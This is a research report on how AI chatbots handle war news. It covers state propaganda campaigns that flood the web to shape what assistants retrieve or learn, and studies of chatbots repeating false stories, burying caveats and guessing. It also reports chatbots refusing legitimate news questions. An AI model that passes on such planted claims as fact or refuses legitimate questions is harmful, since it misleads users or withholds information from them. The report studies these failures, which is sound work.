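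The disagreement is partly about why somebody published the pages and partly about why an assistant retrieved them. Leaked plans can help answer the first question. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under Western sanctions. The files, which are not about Pravda, include a plan for Germany that mentioned 200,000 web pages and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. Another plan proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, with pro-Russian additions in its most-read pages. Bloomberg, which published the story, confirmed that 42 websites shown in the files existed. The documents leave little doubt that the agency wanted to influence chatbots, but its targets don't show what it achieved. Alyukov and colleagues point out that such campaigns often exaggerate their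 influence to justify their budgets.

An experiment could settle why assistants retrieve the pages. Researchers could build a search index, ask an assistant a set of questions, then delete all but one copy of each Pravda article and ask again. If the answers stayed the same, the number of copies would have made no difference, and a single page in a data void would be enough to produce a false answer. If false answers became rarer, the extra copies were contributing to them. Researchers could then restore the copies and add one reliable article on each subject to see whether the assistant relied on it instead. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help show whether the claims had also entered the model through training.

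Existing research doesn't separate the two explanations this cleanly. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Flooding adds questionable sources, and a data void is a shortage of reliable ones. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training text, which suggests that publishing reliable pages would help under either explanation.

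Reliable pages may be scarce for reasons unrelated to Russia. *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, records FDD's Mark Montgomery saying at an event that established media had left a big void in what models cite and that authoritarian governments were eager to fill it. Publishers' paywalls are one likely cause. A warring party can also create the void itself by keeping reporters out of a village and then announcing its capture, so that its own announcement is the only page on the subject.

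### Other governments

Russia dominates this research partly because researchers chose to look for Russian material. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) covers more countries and reports that major AI platforms usually cite propaganda when asked about international conflicts. But FDD counts only propaganda that serves America's adversaries, so an assistant could repeat every Pentagon or Israeli army statement without raising FDD's figure. Neither this figure nor ISD's measures whether assistants treat the two sides of a war evenhandedly.

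Israel has reportedly paid for websites and other content meant to influence how GPT models frame their answers. In September 2025 Clock Tower X filed papers with the US Justice Department as an agent of the Israeli government, working through the advertising group Havas. Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's re-election campaign, runs the company. The web content was part of a contract reportedly worth $6 million over four months, most of which concerned social media aimed at young Americans.

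The public filing describes planned work, so like the Russian leak, it is evidence of intent but not of success. American law requires registered foreign agents to label the material they distribute. An assistant that summarises one of the websites could easily drop that label, giving the user a government's message without the disclosure the law was meant to provide.

A later article, 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, also quotes the marketing of Prio, a firm that offers to find where a brand's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and to strengthen what AI systems retrieve there. This amounts to finding data voids and filling them. Companies mostly buy such services to sell products. Miller counts more than 50 such firms and estimates the market at about $1 billion in 2025.

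Chatbots have also drawn on Chinese state media. In the test NPR ran with NewsGuard, researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

### What a state source can prove

A government's website is excellent evidence of what the government says but much weaker evidence of what happened, especially if the government was involved. Claude and Mistral both found the Russian ministry's claim about Volnoye. Claude used it as evidence of what the ministry said, while Mistral, in its worst answers, used it as evidence of what happened.

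GDI's wider results show the same difference. GDI selected claims with little or no mainstream coverage, and each model repeated them in about 70% of its 128 answers. When Mistral repeated a claim, it presented it as true 48% of the time and flagged or contradicted it 20% of the time. For Claude, the figures were 28% and 60%. Claude had read more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral, so an audit that counted only the sites each model read would have wrongly ranked Claude as the worse of the two.

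ISD's count includes both citations that document Russia's claims and citations that support statements of fact. Gemini, for example, cited a Russian foreign ministry report on what the ministry called "terrorist crimes committed by the Kiev regime". Citing that report is appropriate in a sentence about Moscow's accusations but misleading in a sentence about refugees' behaviour, and ISD counts it in both cases.

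State sources can be good evidence of events, mainly when they admit something damaging. After Ukraine struck a building full of Russian soldiers in Makiivka on New Year's Day 2023, Russia's defence ministry eventually said that 89 had died. Ukraine claimed about 400. The Russian figure makes a much lower toll very unlikely, because the ministry had no reason to invent losses, but it doesn't establish the true number.

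### Should assistants exclude state outlets?

Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies either blacklist Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly and explain who owns them. His comments to WIRED, which ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* reproduces, put more emphasis on giving users context. The EU has blocked RT and Sputnik since 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots in a Reporters Without Borders test still gave users access to the outlets' content.

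Blocking sites may improve accuracy less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim barely changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Other sites may have carried the same claims, and a blocklist can't exclude an RT article copied to an Azerbaijani website unless somebody has already noticed the copy.

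Excluding sources can also silence one side, depending on which sources are removed. Removing the Foundation to Battle Injustice takes nothing away from Russia's stated position, because Russia doesn't present the foundation as its voice. Removing the Kremlin's and the foreign ministry's own pages would remove official statements of that position. A user who asks what stands in the way of peace needs to know Moscow's terms, and the text Moscow published is the most reliable place to check their wording. Reuters will usually have reported the main points, but a reporter may have shortened them or left out a condition that matters later.

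RT and Sputnik often carry officials' statements in full, which is useful when no official text is available, but they also present the Russian government's version of events as news. An assistant could quote them for what officials said without relying on them alone for what happened. This is harder to build than a blacklist, because the system has to assess each sentence instead of each website and keep the attribution at every step from the source passage to the finished answer.

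The same rule should apply to every government at war. An assistant that blocked only Iranian and Russian sites could still have presented US Central Command's discredited denial of the Lamerd strike as fact.

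## Reporting facts that are settled, disputed or not yet known

After finding its sources, an assistant has to decide how firmly to state what they support. Some facts about a war are settled because independent evidence agrees on them, even if a government still denies them. Others are disputed because good evidence points in different directions, or not yet known, usually because no independent observer has been able to check. False balance makes settled facts look disputed, but an assistant can also make the opposite mistake of stating unchecked claims as fact.

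### How assistants handled 15 false stories

In August 2026 NPR published a test of how AI assistants handle the easiest case, claims that fact-checkers had already shown to be false. Its partner, NewsGuard, supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions in English, with web access.

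NPR then checked three things about each answer: whether it opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that passed all three checks counted as a debunk, and one that passed none counted as a complete failure. NPR called the rest "muddled" and counted them as failures too. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

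One of the stories concerned a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia shelled in June. Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI summary corrected the premise.

Meta AI did worse with a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, so a reader who stopped before then would have missed the caveat. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but doubted that it excuses an answer that first repeats the falsehood several times.

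Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The first point has some merit, because a muddled answer is better than a confident falsehood, and a single failure rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The second means that "three quarters" doesn't measure the accuracy of assistants on war news in general. But people who ask about a false story have often just heard it, and the answer matters a lot to them.

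Another weakness of the test is that all 15 stories were false, so an assistant that denied everything would have got full marks. A harder test would include true stories that sound like propaganda, such as the strike on the Minab school.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. This time, an AI answer failed only if it did nothing to challenge the falsehood, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though a search engine needed only one sound link to pass, and a user might never have clicked it. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they addressed, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to.

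### Accuracy on ordinary news

Most questions about a war don't contain a known falsehood. In BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reported this as the assistants misrepresenting the news 45% of the time, but the most common problem was sourcing (31%), such as a link that didn't support the claim. Significant errors of fact or quotation appeared in 20% of the answers.

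The broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences and judged them partly on how they treated the broadcasters' own journalism. Still, the pattern of errors is informative. 46% of answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The question about the death toll of that spring's earthquake in Myanmar was among the worst, at 47%. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants combined articles published at different times into one misleading account. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and also gave the date of his death.

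Newer systems do much better when the question is clear and the answer is easy to find. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from same-day BBC stories in six languages. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right. In a separate one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average when the chatbots answered without a list of options.

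More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found no relevant page or found one about the same subject with different details. When it found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. The BBC is easier to find than most local newspapers, so these results probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy. Even so, every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%.

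The researchers then changed one detail in each of 100 English questions, so that the correct choice was to say there wasn't enough information. One question applied the BBC's description of the people killed in an avalanche to the survivors. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions now scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified 78% of the false premises but chose the correct option only 46% of the time.

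This looks inconsistent with the monastery question, where every chatbot spotted the false premise. The difference is probably because fact-checkers had already written about the monastery, whereas nobody had debunked the errors that Suzgun and colleagues had just invented. A user who confuses two strikes, or gets the date of one wrong, is also making an error that nobody has debunked. Later models may handle such mistakes better, and the test was small, with 100 questions in one language.

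### When the same question gets different answers

A chatbot picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers. In October 2023, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues measured this for *Stochastic lies* (2024). Four people each put 28 questions about Russian disinformation to Perplexity, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, starting a new chat every time. Two of the Perplexity runs differed in accuracy on 3% of the questions, while two of the Bing Chat runs differed on 53%. Bard told one person that Ukraine had not committed genocide in the Donbas region and told another that it might have.

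*LLMs as information warriors* (Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the researchers repeated the test in May 2024, Perplexity's accuracy in English had risen from 61% to 96%. But Gemini, which had replaced Bard, got only 25% right in Russian, down from Bard's 56%. These products are long out of date, but chatbots' answers still vary. In this year's test about the village of Volnoye, Mistral gave several different accounts of whether Russia had captured it.

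### What misplaced confidence costs

The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, is a way to compare a falsely balanced answer with an overconfident one. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An answer of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false.

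If a claim has probability *p* of being true given the evidence, and an assistant conveys a probability of *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². An answer that presents the claim and its denial as equally credible conveys 50% and receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the claim is true. A flat assertion conveys 100% and receives an average penalty of 1 − *p*. Stating *p* itself gives an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*).

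| Probability that the claim is true | Even presentation | Flat assertion | Stating the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Stating the probability that a claim is true is never worse than asserting the claim flatly or presenting both sides as equally likely. Of those two alternatives, flat assertion is better only when the claim is more than 75% likely. At 95%, presenting both sides as equal produces about five times as much error on average as flat assertion, which is almost as good as giving the exact probability. At 60%, the even presentation is almost as good as the exact probability, and flat assertion produces the larger error. Overconfidence therefore does most damage in the first hours after an event, and false balance once the evidence is in.

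An assistant that answers inconsistently can do even worse. Suppose a claim is 60% likely, and the assistant flatly asserts it to six users in ten and denies it to the other four. The average penalty is 0.48, twice the penalty for telling all ten that the claim is somewhat more likely than not.

In practice, the assistant has to estimate, because nobody can calculate that a missile is 95% likely to be American. Misjudging the probability adds the square of the error to the penalty. If an assistant says 75% when the evidence supports 95%, the penalty rises to 0.0875, which is still far better than the penalty for saying 50%. If it says 75% when the evidence supports 60%, the penalty is 0.2625, and saying 50% would have been better. Rough words such as "very likely" are therefore good enough when the evidence is strong, but the assistant has to be more careful not to exaggerate when the evidence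 is weak.

The table puts readers of a balanced account at exactly 50%, but they may not settle there, and Koehler's participants moved only part of the way towards an even split. The score also treats all errors alike, although wrongly blaming an army on the night of an explosion can do more harm than waiting a day to blame the right one.

### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war in Gaza, an explosion hit the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, where many displaced people were sheltering. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) used saved copies of the *Times* website to trace how the newspaper's coverage changed that night. Times below are local to Gaza.

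| Time | What the *Times* website told readers |
|---|---|
| 8:36 p.m. | An Israeli strike killed at least 200 people, according to Gaza's health ministry |
| 8:39 p.m. | The Israeli military is checking the reports |
| 9:09 p.m. | The top headline says that an Israeli strike killed hundreds, according to Palestinian officials |
| 9:25 p.m. | At least 500 people are dead |
| 10:44 p.m. | Israel urges caution while it investigates |
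| 11:01 p.m. | The headline no longer calls the strike Israeli, and a second one says that Israel blames a misfired Palestinian rocket |
| 11:28 p.m. | "Hundreds" replaces 500, and each side blames the other |

Six days later, the paper's editors admitted that the early versions "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and hadn't made clear that nobody could yet verify them. The *Times* had attributed the claim correctly every time, but its headline began with "Israeli Strike". The officials the paper cited had blamed Israel within 97 minutes of the explosion. They could hardly have identified the weapon that quickly, though they could have begun counting bodies.

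The BBC correspondent Jon Donnison said on air that the Israeli military was investigating the explosion. According to Ynetnews, he added that given its size, it was "hard to see what else this could be" other than an Israeli air strike. The BBC published a correction that Thursday. The BBC's deputy head of news, Jonathan Munro, says in Press Gazette's *BBC News deputy CEO says broadcaster ‘doubling down’ on getting language right* (2023) that Donnison "was wrong to speculate".

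An NPR report carried by Michigan Public also lists Reuters and the Associated Press among the organisations that fell short, and mentions claims that the coverage helped inspire protests across the Middle East. Pompilio and Wittes (2023) argued in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected* that officials did far worse than the *Times* at correcting their early statements.

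Donnison had some grounds for his guess, since Israel was bombing the neighbourhood heavily that evening. Suppose a reasonable observer at 9 p.m. thought an Israeli strike 70% likely. Under the Brier score, blaming Israel outright would carry an average penalty of 0.30, and treating the cause as an open question would carry one of 0.25. So even someone who thought Israel was probably responsible should have preferred a headline that left the cause open. A reporter who blamed Serb forces for the Markale market shell in Sarajevo on similar general grounds would have been right, but the same reasoning probably led to the wrong answer at al-Ahli.

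Better evidence arrived over the following days. RUSI's *Gaza hospital* (2023) gives the military analyst Justin Bronk's view on 19 October. He said it was hard to be sure so early, but the evidence looked like part of a failed rocket hitting the car park and setting fuel alight.

In late November, Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that an apparent rocket of a kind commonly used by Palestinian armed groups had hit the grounds of al-Ahli hospital. The crater was about 90 by 60 centimetres, much too small for the large bombs Israel was dropping. A video had recorded the sound of a motor just before the impact, and the large fireball was consistent with burning rocket fuel. Human Rights Watch called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely" but didn't establish who had launched the rocket.

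Hamas rejected the report as biased and inconclusive, according to The National (2023). Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths in war, notes that a video the Israeli military cited as evidence showed a different projectile, and that the research group Forensic Architecture found gaps in Israel's account. Most investigations nevertheless pointed to a Palestinian rocket. Because nobody has publicly produced fragments of the weapon, Airwars still classed the cause as "contested" when it last updated its page, in October 2025.

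If asked about the al-Ahli explosion today, an assistant could say that a misfired Palestinian rocket was probably responsible, that a large Israeli bomb is very unlikely to have been the cause, and that no one has conclusively identified the weapon or who fired it. Saying only that each side blames the other would now leave out most of the evidence, though it was a fair summary at 11:28 that night.

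### How to report a death toll

The death toll at al-Ahli is less certain than the cause. Gaza's health ministry reported 500 deaths that night and 471 the next day, while other counts are much lower. The figure of 500 may have come from a mistranslated statement that counted the injured among the victims, although Airwars records it as the ministry's first death toll.

| Who counted | Deaths | How | Who may be missing, or what is doubtful |
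|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza health ministry | 471 | Official count | Human Rights Watch could not corroborate it |
| Director of al-Shifa hospital | About 250 | His hospital received the victims | Anyone buried without going there |
| US intelligence | Low end of 100 to 300 | Intelligence estimate | The published figure gives outsiders no names to check |
| Airwars | At least 63 | Relatives' posts, news reports and official lists | Victims whom nobody named or described online |

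Human Rights Watch doubted the ministry's figure partly because the ministry reported more dead (471) than injured (342), which is unusual for an explosion. The figure also seemed too high for the visible damage. VOA reported the American estimate and Israel's objection to the ministry's count.

To produce its figure, Airwars searched for condolence messages and interviews with survivors, then matched many of the names to a list of the dead that the health ministry published on 26 October. It generally left out bodies visible only in photographs, in case it had already counted the same people by name. The figure is a minimum and is likely to miss families in which nobody survived to post a message.

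The ministry's list helped Airwars confirm identities and ages even though the ministry's total for this one explosion was doubtful. An assistant should therefore judge each count by its method rather than accept or dismiss everything from the same office. Outsiders can check the entries in a list of names, ages and identity numbers, whereas a round number announced two hours after an explosion has no details to check.

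"Between 63 and 471 people died" would be a poor summary, because a minimum and an official total measure different things. It would also encourage readers to settle on the midpoint, as the imaginary reporter did in the earlier example. A better answer would show why the numbers differ: "Researchers have identified at least 63 of the dead. The health ministry says 471 people died, but the head of the hospital that received the victims put it nearer 250, and US intelligence estimated between 100 and 300, probably towards the lower end."

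When an assistant gives a death toll for a whole war, it should give the date of the count and say whether it covers civilians, soldiers or both. It should also say whether the toll includes people who died of hunger or untreated illness, since a count of violent deaths leaves them out. "Casualties" usually includes the wounded, so an assistant that reports casualties as deaths can overstate the toll several times over.

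Military deaths are especially hard to count because armies hide their own losses and exaggerate the enemy's. In the 2023 audit, chatbots put Russian military deaths up to that August at between 34,000 and 300,000. The researchers judged those answers against a range of 120,000 to 240,000, which combined an American estimate with a higher one from Ukraine, a party to the war. Users would have learned more from a chatbot that gave both estimates and named their sources than from one that picked a number inside the range. Naming the source also gives users something to check if an assistant gives different tolls in Hebrew and Arabic, as GPT-3.5 did.

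### Refusing to answer

Assistants now rarely refuse to answer questions about the news. Broadcasters asked them 3,113 questions for the BBC/EBU report and were refused only 17 times. The report also cites NewsGuard figures showing that chatbots declined 31% of questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard blamed this change for a rise in false answers, but chatbots had also begun searching the web over the same period, which gave them more reasons to answer and more unreliable pages to repeat.

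A BBC journalist who reviewed one of Gemini's answers complained that it filled a gap with explanation when it should have said "we don't know". Researchers at OpenAI trace this habit to training and testing that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can only raise the score. Under the Brier score, which grades stated probabilities, presenting a claim that is 60% likely as certain brings a larger penalty on average than saying the evidence is nearly even.

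Chatbots have also failed to answer questions about well-documented matters. In May 2024, Copilot gave no usable answer to a quarter of the English questions that Makhortykh and colleagues asked. Copilot and Gemini both failed to answer whether Vladimir Putin was responsible for war crimes in Ukraine and whether Crimea's 2014 referendum was illegitimate. The researchers' answer to both was yes, and for Putin they cited the International Criminal Court. The most accurate reply would have said that the court had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest but hadn't tried him, and described what the warrant alleges. On Crimea, a chatbot could at least have reported that the UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid.

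Refusing to answer may not protect a user from propaganda, because the user will probably look elsewhere, perhaps on a search engine. In NPR's test, search engines left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did. The BBC/EBU toolkit for AI developers lists both refusing legitimate news questions and sounding overconfident as faults.

"Not yet known" is an accurate answer if it is true of the exact question at the time. At 9 p.m. on the night of the al-Ahli explosion, the cause was not yet known. By the end of November, it was still not known who had launched the rocket, but an assistant that said the whole explosion was unexplained would have withheld what investigators had found. The phrase is also an evasion when the only source of doubt is one party's denial. In 2024, Gemini often told Russian-speaking users that there was no definitive answer to questions such as whether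 Ukraine's Azov regiment consisted entirely of Nazis. That claim about the regiment is false, and Bard had rejected it seven months earlier.

Saying a fact is "not yet" known also suggests that somebody will eventually find out. A witness at al-Ahli told Human Rights Watch that employees of Gaza's interior ministry had removed all the shrapnel. One Hamas official promised to show the remains of the weapon to the world, while another said the missile had dissolved "like salt in the water". Human Rights Watch asked Israel and the authorities in Gaza to release the evidence they had. An assistant that tells users the weapon remains unidentified should add who reportedly removed the fragments, because otherwise a party can benefit from doubt it created by withholding evidence.

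## Choosing names and legal labels: war, terrorism, genocide

On 8 June 2024, Israeli forces freed four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in central Gaza. Gaza's health ministry said 274 Palestinians died in the raid. English Wikipedia soon had two articles about that day. One described a "rescue operation" and followed the Israeli account, while the other described a "massacre" and used the ministry's figures. In January 2025, after months of argument, editors merged them under the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre".

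An assistant could get every fact about Nuseirat right and still take a side by choosing one of those names. A blander word doesn't avoid the problem. "Raid" leaves out both the hostages and the dead, and "incident" helps people who would rather not discuss the deaths. No wording is neutral, because every name for an event includes some features and leaves out others. But the evidence supports some words much better than others, and how an assistant can tell which ones depends on the kind of label.

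| Kind of label | Examples | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemism with a plain alternative | "Special military operation" | Use the plain word, and attribute the euphemism if it comes up |
| Word of condemnation | "Terrorist" | Describe the act, and say who applies the word |
| Term with a legal definition | "Occupation", "genocide" | Say who has found that the definition is met, and by what standard of proof |

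### Euphemisms

Russia calls its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". Within days of the invasion, its media regulator told outlets not to call it a war or an invasion, and parliament made spreading "false information" about the armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

The Geneva Conventions apply to any armed conflict between states, even if one of them denies being at war, so Moscow's use of "special military operation" doesn't change whether the conflict is a war. An assistant can say "war" and mention the Russian term when a user needs it to follow a speech or a court case. All five chatbots in Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026), including Russia's Alice, chose "war" when asked directly. Direct questions are the easier test, though, and in Policy Genome's audit, DeepSeek sometimes used Kremlin terms in Russian when the question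 was about something else.

Democracies use euphemisms too. In 2011 American officials described the bombing of Libya as "kinetic military action", and the Obama administration argued that it did not amount to "hostilities" of the kind that need approval from Congress. An assistant that puts Russian euphemisms into plain English should do the same with American ones.

### The BBC and the word "terrorist"

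People who agree on every fact about an attack can still disagree about whether to call the attackers terrorists. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed more than 1,100 people in Israel, most of them civilians, and abducted 251. The BBC reported the killings in detail but called the attackers "militants". British ministers and others demanded that it call them "terrorists".

Under the BBC's guidelines, its journalists should not use "terrorist" without attribution. A reporter can quote a minister who uses the word, or say that Britain bans Hamas as a terrorist organisation, but can't apply it in the BBC's own voice. According to Press Gazette's *BBC defends decision not to use word terrorist in Hamas reporting*, the BBC called this its longstanding position and said it had taken the same approach in earlier conflicts between Israel and Hamas. The BBC explains in its guidelines that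 the word carries value judgements and can get in the way of understanding, so it prefers specific words such as "bomber", "gunman" and "kidnapper". John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, said that people use "terrorist" about groups they disapprove of morally, and that the BBC's job is not to tell audiences whom to condemn.

Critics reply that the word "terrorism" has a definition. *The BBC and definition of terrorism* (2019), by BBC Watch, a campaign site that monitors the broadcaster's coverage of Israel, criticised a BBC executive for denying this. It pointed out that British law defines terrorism and that Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, has adopted the definition. The law roughly covers serious violence, or the threat of it, meant to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and the attack of 7 October plainly qualifies.

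In 2013 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the country's legal definition of terrorism is wide enough to cover insurgents who attack soldiers in a civil war abroad. Critics who want broadcasters to follow that definition probably don't want it applied consistently, because broadcasters would then have to use "terrorist" for most of the world's rebels, including some the British government has supported.

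Official lists of terrorist organisations are no better as a standard. In April 2019 the United States put Iran's Revolutionary Guard on its list, and Iran responded by declaring US Central Command a terrorist organisation. An assistant that followed the law of each user's country would call different forces terrorist in Washington and Tehran, and one that followed American law everywhere would use one side's vocabulary in the current war.

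Reaction's *The BBC has blundered* argues more convincingly that leaving out an accurate word is itself a value judgement. The broadcaster who wrote it uses the word "terror" when it is useful, but doesn't dwell on it, and reports that Sky and ITV News have similar policies. The complaint has some force against "militant", which could equally describe someone who has never shot anybody. Later in October 2023 the BBC stopped using "militants" as its default term for Hamas and more often told audiences that Britain and other governments ban the group as terrorist. It kept the attribution rule. Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict* describes a later staff briefing that also includes the rule.

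Some of the BBC's reasons for attributing the word "terrorist" don't apply to an AI assistant, which has no correspondents to protect and doesn't need to interview Hamas commanders. But an assistant has users in almost every country, so attribution is more useful to it than to a British broadcaster. It can say that gunmen led by Hamas, which Britain, the United States and the European Union list as a terrorist organisation, shot families in their homes and young people at a music festival. That sentence gives a reader more information than "terrorists attacked Israel", and it doesn't play down what Hamas did.

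Calling the attack itself terrorism is also defensible, as long as the assistant uses the word whenever any group kills civilians to spread fear for political ends. GPT-3.5 used "terrorist" far more often in Hebrew than in Arabic, which would have violated both the BBC's policy and the one favored by the BBC's critics.

### "Occupation", a legal term with a fairly clear answer

In international law, a territory is occupied when a hostile army actually has authority over it. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, has called the West Bank occupied, as have nearly all governments. Israel's Supreme Court has also treated it as held under "belligerent occupation". Israel's government prefers to call the West Bank "disputed", and in 2021 editors of the Hebrew Wikipedia changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of their article about it. An assistant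 can therefore use "occupied" as a plain description and add that Israel's government objects.

Gaza's status is harder to label for the years between 2005, when Israel withdrew its settlers and ground troops, and the start of the war in 2023. In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the ICJ said Israel still had obligations as an occupier there to the extent that it had kept control, for example over the borders and airspace. An assistant's answer about those years needs to include that qualification.

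### What counts as genocide

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Any of these acts is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", meaning because it is that group.

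Genocide differs from other mass killing because it requires intent to destroy a protected group. An army that bombs a city without caring how many civilians die may be committing war crimes, and one that attacks civilians as a policy may be committing crimes against humanity, but neither is committing genocide unless it has that intent. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a death toll alone can't prove or rule out genocide.

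Governments seldom write such an intention down, so courts usually have to infer it from conduct. The ICJ infers genocidal intent only if it is the "only reasonable inference" from the evidence. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written before the court's latest ruling, argued that this test and the court's demand for "fully conclusive" evidence were designed to make findings of genocide rare. In 2007 the court accepted that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, but held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish it.

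On 19 November 2026 the court held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time. The Straits Times' *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026), a Reuters report, says that nine of the 15 judges found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017 Myanmar's forces killed around 10,000 people, burned homes, committed widespread sexual violence and drove more than 700,000 people out of the country. Myanmar had argued that it was fighting insurgents. The court kept the "only reasonable inference" test but held that a state can have military and genocidal aims at the same time.

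### The dispute over Gaza

Since South Africa brought its case against Israel in December 2023, several international bodies have made decisions about the war. People often quote these decisions as if they were all about the same question.

| Body | What it decided | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ, January 2024 | Israel must take steps to prevent genocide while the case continues | At least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians were plausible |
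| International Criminal Court, November 2024 | Arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, for war crimes and crimes against humanity but not genocide | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| UN Commission of Inquiry, September 2025 | Israel has committed genocide | Reasonable grounds to conclude |
| ICJ, final judgment | Pending | Genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference |

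People misreport the court's January 2024 order more often than any other. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Long wait for decision in SA's genocide case at ICJ* (2026) correctly describes the finding as one about rights. The court did not decide that it was plausible that Israel was committing genocide, as Joan Donoghue, its president at the time, later clarified in a BBC interview.

The Commission of Inquiry is a panel of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, so its conclusion is not the position of the UN as a whole. On 16 September 2025 it found that Israel had committed four of the five acts, all except the transfer of children (UN (2025)). It cited evidence including the scale of the killing, the blocking of aid, forced displacement and the destruction of a fertility clinic, and said that Netanyahu and other leaders had incited genocide (The New Arab's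 *UN experts confirms what Palestinians have long said* (2025)). It also concluded that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the evidence as a whole, which is the test the ICJ uses. However, the Commission made its findings to the lower standard of "reasonable grounds" and without the full hearing of both parties that a court holds.

Israel rejected the Commission's report as false. In March 2026 it filed its defence at the ICJ, a brief of about 1,000 pages according to The Jerusalem Post. JNS's *Israel rejects South Africa's blood libel genocide case* summarises the main points. Israel says that it was defending itself after 7 October, targeted Hamas and not civilians, and made great efforts to limit harm and let aid in. It also says that Hamas used Gazans as human shields and that the court has no jurisdiction.

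Hearings in the case are unlikely before the end of 2029, since South Africa's reply is due in November 2027 and Israel's in May 2029. Even the meaning of the Convention is in dispute. Karsu (2026) reports in *Four States File Declarations of Intervention in South Africa v. Israel* that the United States, Hungary, Fiji and Namibia have asked to put their interpretations to the court.

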